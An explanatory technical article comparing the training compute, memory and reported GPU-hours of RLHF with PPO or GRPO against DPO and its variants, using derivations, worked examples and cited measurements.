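# The training cost of DPO-family methods and RLHF, and when a slower method is worth it

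## What are RLHF and direct alignment, and what does "overhead" mean here?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct alignment are two families of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. RLHF fits a separate model to those judgements and uses it to score new text that the language model generates during training. Direct alignment methods skip the separate model and the new text, and train on the stored judgements with an ordinary supervised loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the best known of these methods. Researchers have since published many refinements of DPO, many of which take somewhat longer to train than the original.

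### Demonstrations and preference pairs

Pretraining on a large body of text teaches a model to continue text plausibly, which is a different skill from answering a request. The usual first correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to reproduce them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, describes fine-tuning GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts.

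Writing a good demonstration takes skill, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. A preference pair records one such judgement as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response advises blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and soaking the shirt in detergent. The other explains where wine gets its colour but not how to remove the stain. A labeler prefers the first response, so it becomes $y_w$ and the second becomes $y_l$.

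Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that the rankings can also come from other language models, which can supply the responses too, or from votes on public forums. Researchers often use the name RLHF in those cases as well.

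### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF starts from the SFT model and a set of preference pairs. Its first product is a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by swapping the layer that predicts the next token for one that outputs a score. To connect scores with judgements they assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that a labeler prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the reward model gives the stain advice 1.5 and the colour lecture 0.5, the predicted probability that the labeler picks the stain advice is $\sigma(1.0)$, or about 73%, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model $r_\phi$ to make the recorded choices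 as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

The reinforcement learning stage comes next. The language model under training, which the field calls the policy and writes $\pi_\theta$, receives a prompt and generates a response of its own. Such a response is a rollout. The aim is a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model:

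$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A policy that drifts too far may produce poor responses that still score well, or repeat a single high-scoring answer.

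Once the reward model is trained, the two stored answers to the wine prompt are no longer needed. The policy writes a fresh answer, perhaps one that recommends white vinegar, and the reward model scores it. Choosing words is a discrete step, so the training software cannot simply differentiate the reward back through the text. Developers instead use a reinforcement learning algorithm, which in classical RLHF is proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO raises or lowers each token's probability depending on the response's reward, and tracks the ratio between that probability under the current policy and under the policy that generated the response. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) proposes clipping this ratio to a narrow interval around 1, which removes the incentive for any single large update.

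"How the response turned out" needs a yardstick, and a further network, the critic, provides it by estimating at each token the reward still to come. PPO reinforces tokens that lead to a better result than the critic predicted. That makes four models, which Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, give as the minimum for PPO:

| Model | Starting point | Updated during PPO? | Job |
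|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (or actor) | Copy of the SFT model | Yes | Writes the rollouts; becomes the finished model |
| Reference model | Copy of the SFT model | No | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Fitted to the preference pairs | No | Scores each rollout |
| Critic (or value model) | Copy of the reward model | Yes | Estimates the reward still to come at each token |

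The four models need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute.

One cycle of PPO therefore runs these models six times, according to *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). The policy generates responses, the reward model, reference model and critic each process them, and then the policy and critic each train on them. Generation is the slow part because the policy must produce its tokens one after another. Some newer algorithms omit the critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is common in training reasoning models, generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of its group, but it still has to generate and score them.

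### How DPO removes the reward model and the rollouts

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and used the known fact that the best policy $\pi^*$ for any reward function $r$ has an exact formula.

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, so nobody can use the formula directly. Solving it for the reward, however, gives

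$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both and cancels. What remains can go straight into the reward model's loss, with the policy under training in the place of $\pi^*$. Each response then enters through a log-ratio, $\rho_w$ for the chosen one and $\rho_l$ for the rejected one:

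$$\rho_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\rho_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
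- $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole response $y$ given the prompt; $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training changes.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
- $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier the policy makes each response than the reference model does.
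- $\beta$ carries over from the KL penalty. A higher value holds the policy closer to the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\log$ the natural logarithm.

Suppose that, for the wine prompt, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the stain advice and −35 to the colour lecture. When training begins, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Some steps later, the policy assigns −38 to the advice and −36 to the lecture, so the log-ratios are +2 and −1. Their difference is 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, relative to the reference model, produce larger updates than pairs it already orders correctly.

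DPO needs no reward model because it uses $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, which can be computed from the policy and reference model alone. It needs no rollouts because its loss averages over stored pairs, whereas the RLHF objective averages over responses sampled from the policy. Without rollouts, there is nothing for a critic to estimate. DPO therefore uses two models instead of four and skips the separate stage of reward-model training.

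The derivation shows that the two methods share an optimum if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, but not that they produce the same model from a finite set of pairs. Ivison and colleagues raise the concern that DPO may explore less and train a worse model because it learns from a fixed set of old responses, whereas PPO learns from scores on the current policy's responses.

### The relatives of DPO

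The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups DPO with other "direct alignment algorithms", which pursue the RLHF objective without a reward model or a reinforcement learning optimizer. DPO was not quite the first of these, but it is the one that became popular. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts DPO's descendants by what they change: the data, the learning framework, the constraint that ties the policy to the reference model, or a property of the resulting model, such as a bias towards long answers. A few of these variants recur throughout the literature on cost.

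- IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains IPO as a guard against the overconfident policies that can result.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs no pairs. In *KTO* (2024) each response simply carries a label, desirable or undesirable, so a thumbs-up on the stain advice would be enough.
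- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a preference term to the SFT loss. As the title of *ORPO* (2024) advertises, it merges the two training stages into one and needs no reference model.
- SimPO (simple preference optimization) also drops the reference model. *SimPO* (2024) takes the average log-probability per token as the reward and asks the chosen response to win by a set margin. Its target is a mismatch visible in the wine example, where DPO's implicit reward already favours the stain advice although the policy remains likelier to write the lecture.
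- Token-level variants work below the level of the whole response. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a KL term at every token; TIS-DPO and SparsePO, both of which *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) analyses, give some tokens more weight than others.
- Online DPO keeps the loss and changes the data. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a reward model or another language model picks the better one, and training proceeds on that new pair. Iterative versions do the same in rounds, with a fresh batch of pairs each time.

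It is therefore hard to judge a method's training cost from the label "DPO variant". ORPO and SimPO require running one fewer model than DPO, while online DPO brings back the rollouts that DPO was designed to avoid.

### Units of cost, and win rate

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Counting FLOPs measures the amount of arithmetic in a training run, regardless of the hardware. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures speed.) Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a run to its end. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor allocated for one hour, whether busy or idle, so a three-hour run on eight GPUs uses 24 GPU-hours.

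Overhead is the extra cost of a method as a percentage of a baseline's cost:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{\text{cost of the method} - \text{cost of the baseline}}{\text{cost of the baseline}} \times 100\%$$

An overhead figure needs a stated baseline to be meaningful. It also depends on whether it compares training times or speeds. A method that takes 20% more time per example processes about 17% fewer examples per hour, and either number is a fair measure of the slowdown.

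Overhead has to be weighed against model quality. The most common measure of quality in this literature is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Ouyang and colleagues had human labelers compare each model's outputs with those of their largest SFT model, while Rafailov and colleagues mostly used GPT-4 as the judge. If ties are split evenly, 50% means the judge has no overall preference. A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, so 60% against a well-tuned DPO model is a much stronger result than 60% against a weak SFT model.

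### Two baselines

Suppose that on the same task, plain DPO takes 10 GPU-hours, a refined variant of DPO takes 12, and RLHF with PPO takes 50. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Method | GPU-hours | Compared with DPO | Compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10 | – | 80% cheaper |
| DPO variant | 12 | 20% slower | 76% cheaper |
| PPO | 50 | 400% slower | – |

The variant takes 20% longer to train than DPO. Since DPO takes 80% less time than PPO, the variant still takes 76% less. When a paper on a DPO variant reports a modest slowdown, the comparison is nearly always with DPO. A reader who takes it as a comparison with RLHF will wrongly conclude that direct alignment has lost its advantage in training time, when the variant has given up only four percentage points of the saving. The 76% saving over PPO is also not a reason to choose the variant over DPO, because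 DPO already saves more.

The two baselines also require different evidence. Someone choosing between direct alignment and RLHF needs to know how much another 40 or so GPU-hours would improve the model. The variant takes 2 GPU-hours more than DPO, and that time could instead be used to train plain DPO on more pairs or try another value of $\beta$, so a fair test of the variant gives DPO the extra 2 hours as well.

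## Where does the computation go in each method?

Most of the computation in a training run is passing text through large networks, so counting the passes gives a fair first estimate of the total. For a model with $N$ parameters, the forward pass takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about $4N$, because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the values passed between layers. A model in training therefore uses about $6N$ FLOPs per token, while a frozen model uses about $2N$ because it only runs the forward pass.

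The counts below are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that every response has $T$ tokens and that all the models are the same size. They ignore prompts and the part of attention whose computation per token grows with the length of the text. Including prompts would raise the totals but barely change the ratios between methods, because prompts lengthen every method's passes in the same proportion. For an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, including the ignored part of attention would add under 1% to the computation at 500 tokens and about a quarter at 16,000.

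### Operations per pair and per response

DPO trains the policy on both responses in a pair, or $2T$ tokens, and runs the reference model forward over the same tokens:

$$\underbrace{2T \times 6N}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{2T \times 2N}_{\text{reference}} = 12NT + 4NT = 16NT$$

A method that needs no reference pass costs $12NT$ per pair.

In addition to the six model runs in each PPO cycle, common training software adds a seventh, in which the policy processes the finished response again to record the token probabilities needed for PPO's clipped ratio. PPO can also make several rounds of updates, called update epochs, on the same batch of rollouts. Each additional epoch repeats only the steps in the two training rows of this table.

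| Step | DPO, per pair | PPO, per response | GRPO, per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy generates the response | – | $2NT$ | $2NT$ |
| Policy records token probabilities | – | $2NT$ | $2NT$ |
| Reference model, forward | $4NT$ | $2NT$ | $2NT$ |
| Reward model, forward | – | $2NT$ | $2NT$ |
| Critic, forward | – | $2NT$ | – |
| Policy training, one epoch | $12NT$ | $6NT$ | $6NT$ |
| Critic training, one epoch | – | $6NT$ | – |
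| **Total, one update epoch** | $16NT$ | $22NT$ | $14NT$ |
| **Total, four update epochs** | – | $58NT$ | $32NT$ |

The DPO column covers two responses and the others cover one. DPO takes $8NT$ operations per response, so PPO takes 2.75 times as many with one update epoch and 7.25 times as many with four. If PPO generates one response for each prompt in the preference data and runs one update epoch, the PPO-to-DPO ratio per prompt is only 22 to 16. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how many rollouts the PPO run uses.

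RLHF also has to train the reward model, which takes a forward and a backward pass over both responses, or $12NT$ per pair if the reward model is as large as the policy. It is often much smaller. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi et al., 2023) trained a 13B policy with a 350-million-parameter reward model, and training the reward model took a quarter of an hour of the pipeline's 13.6 hours.

### What GRPO saves by removing the critic

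GRPO replaces the critic's estimates with a comparison inside each group of responses. If the policy generates $K$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, response $i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

and training makes responses with positive scores more likely. Suppose four answers to the wine-stain prompt earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the scores are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

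Averaging four numbers takes almost no compute, whereas the critic takes $2NT$ to run and $6NT$ to train. Removing it cuts the compute per response by 36%, from $22NT$ to $14NT$. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical analysis of these training pipelines, likewise attributes the difference between PPO and GRPO to the critic's passes over every response and the memory it occupies.

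Without a critic, GRPO's basic form applies one score to the whole response, whereas PPO uses the critic's token-by-token estimates to help identify which parts deserve credit. GRPO uses less computation per response but needs a group of responses. A group of eight takes $112NT$, while PPO can train on a single response with $22NT$. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, which saves another $2NT$ per response.

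### Why generation takes more time than its share of the arithmetic

Generation accounts for $2NT$ of PPO's $22NT$ operations, or 9%, and for less if PPO makes several update epochs, but it takes a far larger share of the time. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took 64% to 82% of each iteration when training Llama-3.1-8B on eight A40 GPUs, with the higher shares at longer maximum response lengths. Other systems papers give similar figures: nearly 70% on average in *EfficientRollout* (2026), more than 68.4% in *RLHFSpec* (2025), and 80% for a 7B model in *OpenRLHF* (2024).

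The reason is the order in which the operations happen. When a model trains on a stored response, all the tokens already exist, so the GPU can process every position at once. When a model generates a response, token 101 depends on token 100, so the GPU has to finish one forward pass before it can start the next. Besta and colleagues make this precise with work-depth analysis, a standard way to study parallel algorithms. Work is the total number of operations. Depth is the longest chain of operations that have to happen in sequence, which limits the speed of a program no matter how many processors it has. If $D_f$ is the depth of one forward pass, then generating $T$ tokens has depth

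$$D_{\text{gen}} = \Theta(T \cdot D_f)$$

where $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to". PPO and GRPO both have this term, so removing the critic does nothing to shorten the chain. DPO does not have it. Its chain is roughly one forward and one backward pass, whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000, and Besta and colleagues conclude that DPO behaves much more like supervised fine-tuning than like reinforcement learning.

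A long chain would matter less if each link kept the GPU busy, but it usually does not. To produce one token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory, and then it does very little arithmetic with them. *EfficientRollout* approximates the time for a decoding step (the generation of one more token) as whichever takes longer, moving the data or doing the arithmetic:

$$\text{time} \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\; \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{arithmetic speed}}\right)$$

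An H100 GPU can perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and read 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, according to Baseten's *2.4 Calculating Inference Bottlenecks*. Reading the 16 GB of weights in an 8B model therefore takes about 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds. Generating a single 500-token response takes about 2.4 seconds because the GPU reads the weights again for each token. A forward pass over the same 500 tokens, once they exist, uses the same number of FLOPs but would take about 8 milliseconds at peak speed.

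The main remedy is to generate many responses at once, because the GPUs can then read the weights once for all of them. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) explains that, in small batches, adding responses barely changes the time per step. In measurements by Zhao and colleagues, with the model split across pairs of GPUs, a decoding step took 15.4 milliseconds for one response and 24.4 milliseconds for 128.

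On the H100 figures, arithmetic would take as long as memory traffic at roughly 295 simultaneous responses, but the GPU often runs out of memory before that. During generation, it keeps a key-value (KV) cache of intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. With standard attention, the 8B model described above would need about 0.26 GB of cache for each 500-token response, or 77 GB for 295 of them. The weights need another 16 GB, and an H100 typically has 80 GB in total. Many newer models reduce the cache by sharing parts of it between attention heads.

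Responses also differ in length. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 128 maths problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and a few very long answers left the GPUs mostly idle after the rest had finished. Average throughput fell from 13.71 trillion operations per second on each GPU to 0.11 trillion near the end. Across the length limits they tested, the period with only one unfinished response took up 46% to 82% of generation time. Responses to reasoning problems vary unusually widely in length, so this part of the penalty should be smaller for short chat answers.

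Better scheduling recovers some of the loss. Zhao and colleagues' system shortened training iterations by up to 27% by spreading the model across more GPUs when few responses remain unfinished. Besta and colleagues note that the reward model can score finished responses while the policy generates others, so generation is not always the bottleneck. Developers can also let generation run ahead of training, but the policy then learns from responses that an older version of itself produced. None of these methods reduces the number of sequential steps needed to generate a single response.

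### Memory

A model in training needs about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter. A common arrangement stores the weights and gradients at 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weights at 4 bytes, and two running averages for the Adam optimizer at 4 bytes each. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. The totals for equal-sized models follow directly:

| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Bytes | At 8B parameters |
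|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without a reference model | Policy | – | $16N$ | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | $18N$ | 144 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward | $20N$ | 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | $36N$ | 288 GB |

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, and nearly all of the difference comes from the critic. DPO would need at least two 80 GB GPUs to hold these numbers, and PPO would need at least four. Both need more in practice because training also stores activations (the intermediate values that the backward pass uses). PPO also needs room for the KV cache.

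Memory also affects speed. According to *OpenRLHF*, frameworks that put all four of PPO's models on the same GPUs leave too little memory for large generation batches, and small batches slow generation. Frozen models are easier to fit in memory than trained ones because developers can compress them, move them to ordinary computer memory or run them on separate machines.

### A worked example

Take an 8B model, 60,000 preference pairs and 500 tokens per response. One pass of DPO over the data requires

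$$16 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 500 \times 60{,}000 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Training software rarely reaches a GPU's peak speed. At 40% of the H100's peak, or about 396 trillion operations per second, the run takes roughly 9,700 GPU-seconds (2.7 GPU-hours).

Suppose PPO generates one response for each of the 60,000 prompts and trains on them for one epoch. The count gives 3.7 GPU-hours for PPO and 2.0 for training a full-sized reward model. The total of 5.7 is about twice DPO's, but it is too low because it assumes that generation also runs at 40% of peak. If generation takes 70% of PPO's time, as in several of the systems above, the PPO stage takes about 11 GPU-hours and the total rises to about 13, nearly five times DPO's. Measured comparisons of whole runs vary even more because experimenters choose how many rollouts to use.

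The DPO estimate of 2.7 GPU-hours can be compared with measured throughput. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) reports training speeds on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, using eight H100s. An ordinary implementation processed 18.4 pairs per second, which would mean about 7.2 GPU-hours for 60,000 pairs. A better-organised one processed 45.5 per second, or about 2.9 GPU-hours. The comparison is loose because the texts were shorter than those in the example, with a median length of 409 tokens, and the throughput tables do not name the model, although other experiments in the paper use 7B models. Still, 2.7 GPU-hours looks more like what well-tuned software would need than what a default setup would.

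### What engineering removes

The difference between those two implementations is sequence packing. GPUs process texts in batches, and software normally pads the shorter texts with blank tokens so that all have the same length. Packing instead places several texts end to end, with a mask that stops them from affecting one another. It made DPO 2.5 times as fast on UltraFeedback and 3.3 times as fast on HH-RLHF, a set of mostly short conversations. Both gains are much larger than a 20% slowdown, so a fair comparison of two methods' training speeds requires equally efficient software.

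Shared prompts offer another saving. Standard DPO code feeds the model the prompt with the chosen response and then the same prompt with the rejected response, so the model processes the prompt twice. Wang and Hegde put the prompt and both responses into one sequence and mask the chosen response from the rejected one. The probabilities come out the same, and the prompt passes through the model only once. For a prompt of $p$ tokens and responses of $c$ tokens each, the ideal speedup is

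$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}$$

The ideal speedup is 1.33 when the prompt and response are equally long, and it approaches 2 for very long prompts. The table compares the ideal speedup, computed here from each dataset's median ratio, with the paper's measured speedups over the fastest standard attention code.

| Dataset | Prompt length ÷ response length | Ideal speedup | Measured, without packing | Measured, both packed |
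|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Capybara | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| HH-RLHF | 2.15 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| MetaMath-DPO | 3.91 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Tulu-Helpsteer | 6.34 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| TLDR | 11.14 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.35 |

The shortfall is greatest when texts are short, because removing tokens saves little time if the GPU was already underused. The special mask also requires attention code that runs somewhat slower than the fastest alternative. Packing and prefix sharing did not reduce quality. Models trained with them scored between 7.0 and 7.4 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of ten, compared with 7.0 to 7.2 for models trained the ordinary way.

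Developers can also save computation on the reference model. It stays fixed during a DPO run, so its log-probabilities for the stored responses do too. When training its Yi-Lightning model, the Chinese company 01.AI computed these log-probabilities before each training iteration and looked them up afterwards (*Yi-Lightning Technical Report*, 2024). It also reused the KV cache of the shared prompt within each pair. The report describes the combined savings as substantial but gives no figure.

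Caching always frees the memory that the reference model would occupy during training, which is 16 GB for an 8B model. It reduces computation only if the cached log-probabilities are used more than once. With one pass over the data, computing them still takes $4NT$ per pair, but this happens before training. Over three passes, the total computation per pair falls from $48NT$ to $40NT$, or 17%. The saving grows if a developer trains several models on the same data, for example to compare values of $\beta$, because the cached log-probabilities do not depend on $\beta$.

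The $16NT$ count excludes the compute needed to create the preference pairs. In Yi-Lightning's online stage, the developers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to choose a pair from them. If the reward model were as large as the policy, generating and scoring those responses would add $64NT$ per pair, four times the compute of the DPO update itself.

### SimPO as a test of the count

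SimPO has no reference model, so it needs $12NT$ FLOPs per pair, compared with $16NT$ for DPO, a predicted saving of 25%. *SimPO* reports a slightly smaller saving of roughly 20% in measured run time, for Llama-3-8B on eight H100s.

One possible explanation is activation recomputation, a common way to save memory by discarding activations and computing them again during the backward pass. It adds another forward pass of the policy, or $4NT$ per pair, to both methods. SimPO then needs $16NT$ and DPO needs $20NT$, so the predicted saving is 20%. Fixed overhead, such as loading data and communication between GPUs, would also lower the saving. Relative to SimPO, the same measurement is a 25% overhead for DPO. A variant of DPO that adds one more frozen-model pass over both responses would need another $4NT$ of computation.

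SimPO's peak memory per GPU was about 10% lower than DPO's. The reference model accounts for 2 of DPO's 18 bytes per parameter, or 11%, but peak memory also includes activations, so the close match between the two percentages may be partly luck. SimPO's developers note that DPO could use equally little memory if it ran the reference passes separately from training, as caching does, but that standard implementations do not do this.

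## How is training cost reported, and what do GPU-hour figures leave out?

Papers on preference training usually report how long their runs took rather than a FLOP count, which would be the same on any hardware. They report this time in several forms and often omit the information needed to convert between them.

| Form | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Estimating a bill or booking a cluster | Depends on the GPU model and on how busy the software keeps it |
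| Wall-clock time on named hardware | Planning when a run will finish | Falls when a developer adds GPUs, even if the total cost does not |
| Seconds per step | Comparing two losses in the same code | Excludes start-up and data preparation, and batch sizes may differ |
| Ratio to DPO | Judging a variant's slowdown at a glance | Depends on how efficient the DPO code is |
| FLOPs | Comparing methods across hardware | Counts slow, sequential generation as if it ran at training speed |
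| Time to reach a target score | Giving credit to a method that learns faster | Depends on the target, the judge and how well each method was tuned |

Reporting a method's GPU-hours as a ratio to DPO's cancels out differences in hardware, but not in software. Suppose plain DPO takes 10 GPU-hours and a variant adds 1 GPU-hour of data preparation, an overhead of 10%. Sequence packing made DPO 2.5 times as fast on UltraFeedback. If it does the same here, the baseline falls to 4 GPU-hours while the preparation still takes 1, so the overhead rises to 25%.

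### Hours on different GPUs

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), a paper on using a reward model to steer generation, includes a table of training times in which DPO runs on an A40 and PPO runs on A100s. By Nvidia's specifications, an 80 GB A100 performs about 2.1 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an A40 and reads its memory about 2.9 times as fast. No single conversion factor makes the two training times comparable, because the factor is closer to 2.1 for DPO, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and closer to 2.9 for PPO's generation stage, where memory traffic usually is.

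The DPO run in that table also uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Frozen weights need no gradients of their own, so training takes about $4N$ FLOPs per token instead of $6N$, and the optimizer stores far less. GPU-hours for LoRA and full fine-tuning are therefore not comparable, even on identical GPUs.

### Work that moves out of the training run

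A method can also appear to need little compute because its most compute-heavy step comes before training. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes DMAPO, which trains on a small, carefully selected set of examples. Mistral-7B writes four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of another model, Qwen3-8B, grade every answer for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth looks for flaws. DMAPO keeps an answer only if its grades are close together and either all high or all low, which leaves 1,871 of the 54,236 answers. It then trains on these using KTO, which learns from single labelled responses.

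The paper's cost table, in hours on 80 GB A100s, separates the stages:

| Method | Generation | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | – | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| SPPO | – | – | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DMAPO | 6.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 13.8 |

Training with DMAPO takes 70% less GPU time than training with DPO. But when the time spent producing the training examples is included, DMAPO takes nearly seven times as much GPU time as DPO and more than twice as much as REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic. Each example kept for training takes about 25 GPU-seconds to produce and about one to train on. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that DMAPO shifts compute to an earlier stage and does not minimize the total.

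Even this table has gaps. REINFORCE++ and SPPO both generate responses, but their generation cells are blank, presumably because the time is included under training. DPO's cells are blank because it uses UltraFeedback, whose responses and ratings other people had already produced. Counting those cells as zero is accurate only for a developer who can download the data instead of creating it. The table also lists 2.0 training hours each for DPO, ORPO and SimPO, although only DPO runs a reference model. SimPO's developers measured a saving of about 20%, so the training figures may be too coarse to show differences of that size.

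How much of DMAPO's preparation time to count toward each run depends on how often a developer reuses the selected data. Ten KTO runs on the same 1,871 examples would take 19.2 A100-hours including the preparation, slightly less than the 20 hours for ten DPO runs. But a developer who switches to a different base model has to generate and grade the answers again.

### Tuning, failed runs and evaluation

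Ten runs is a plausible number. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. For the 4B model, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best model would win roughly 85% of comparisons with the worst. The worst combinations made the model worse than the SFT checkpoint it started from. Good settings for one model size or dataset often failed on another, so developers cannot simply copy them from an earlier paper.

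The study reports its compute in unusual detail. It used 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, 8,454 for training and 3,395 for evaluation. The table shows the runs on its main dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, which has about 259,000 training pairs. The hours per run were calculated for this report, assuming that the training hours cover only the combinations the paper lists.

| Qwen3 model | Runs | Training GPU-hours | Per run | Evaluation GPU-hours |
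|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 234 | 23 | 410 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 315 | 32 | 356 |
| 4B | 18 | 1,787 | 99 | 723 |
| 8B | 15 | 1,578 | 105 | 500 |
| 14B | 17 | 2,809 | 165 | 614 |

A paper that reported only the winning 8B run would report 105 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2,078 spent on training and evaluating the 8B models. Developers would not normally search as thoroughly as this study did, or evaluate intermediate checkpoints with two different judges. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings after about 30% of training usually resembled the final ones. Training nine combinations for 30% of a run and finishing only the best would take as much compute as 3.4 full runs, far less than the full search.

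The paper also lists what its account leaves out: crashed or cancelled runs, the SFT stage, and the simulations of automated search. For resubmitted evaluations, it counts only the last completed job.

GPU-hours do not follow model size closely in these runs. On Dolci, going from 4B to 8B parameters doubled the arithmetic but raised the hours per run by only 6%. Both models used a memory-saving scheme that splits the weights across eight GPUs, which adds communication. On 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the 4B model did not need that scheme and took 8 GPU-hours per run, against 19 for the 8B model. Splitting the weights may therefore explain part of the 4B model's high GPU-hours on Dolci. It cannot fully explain why hours don't follow size, because the 14B model used the same scheme on UltraFeedback and took slightly fewer hours than the 8B model.

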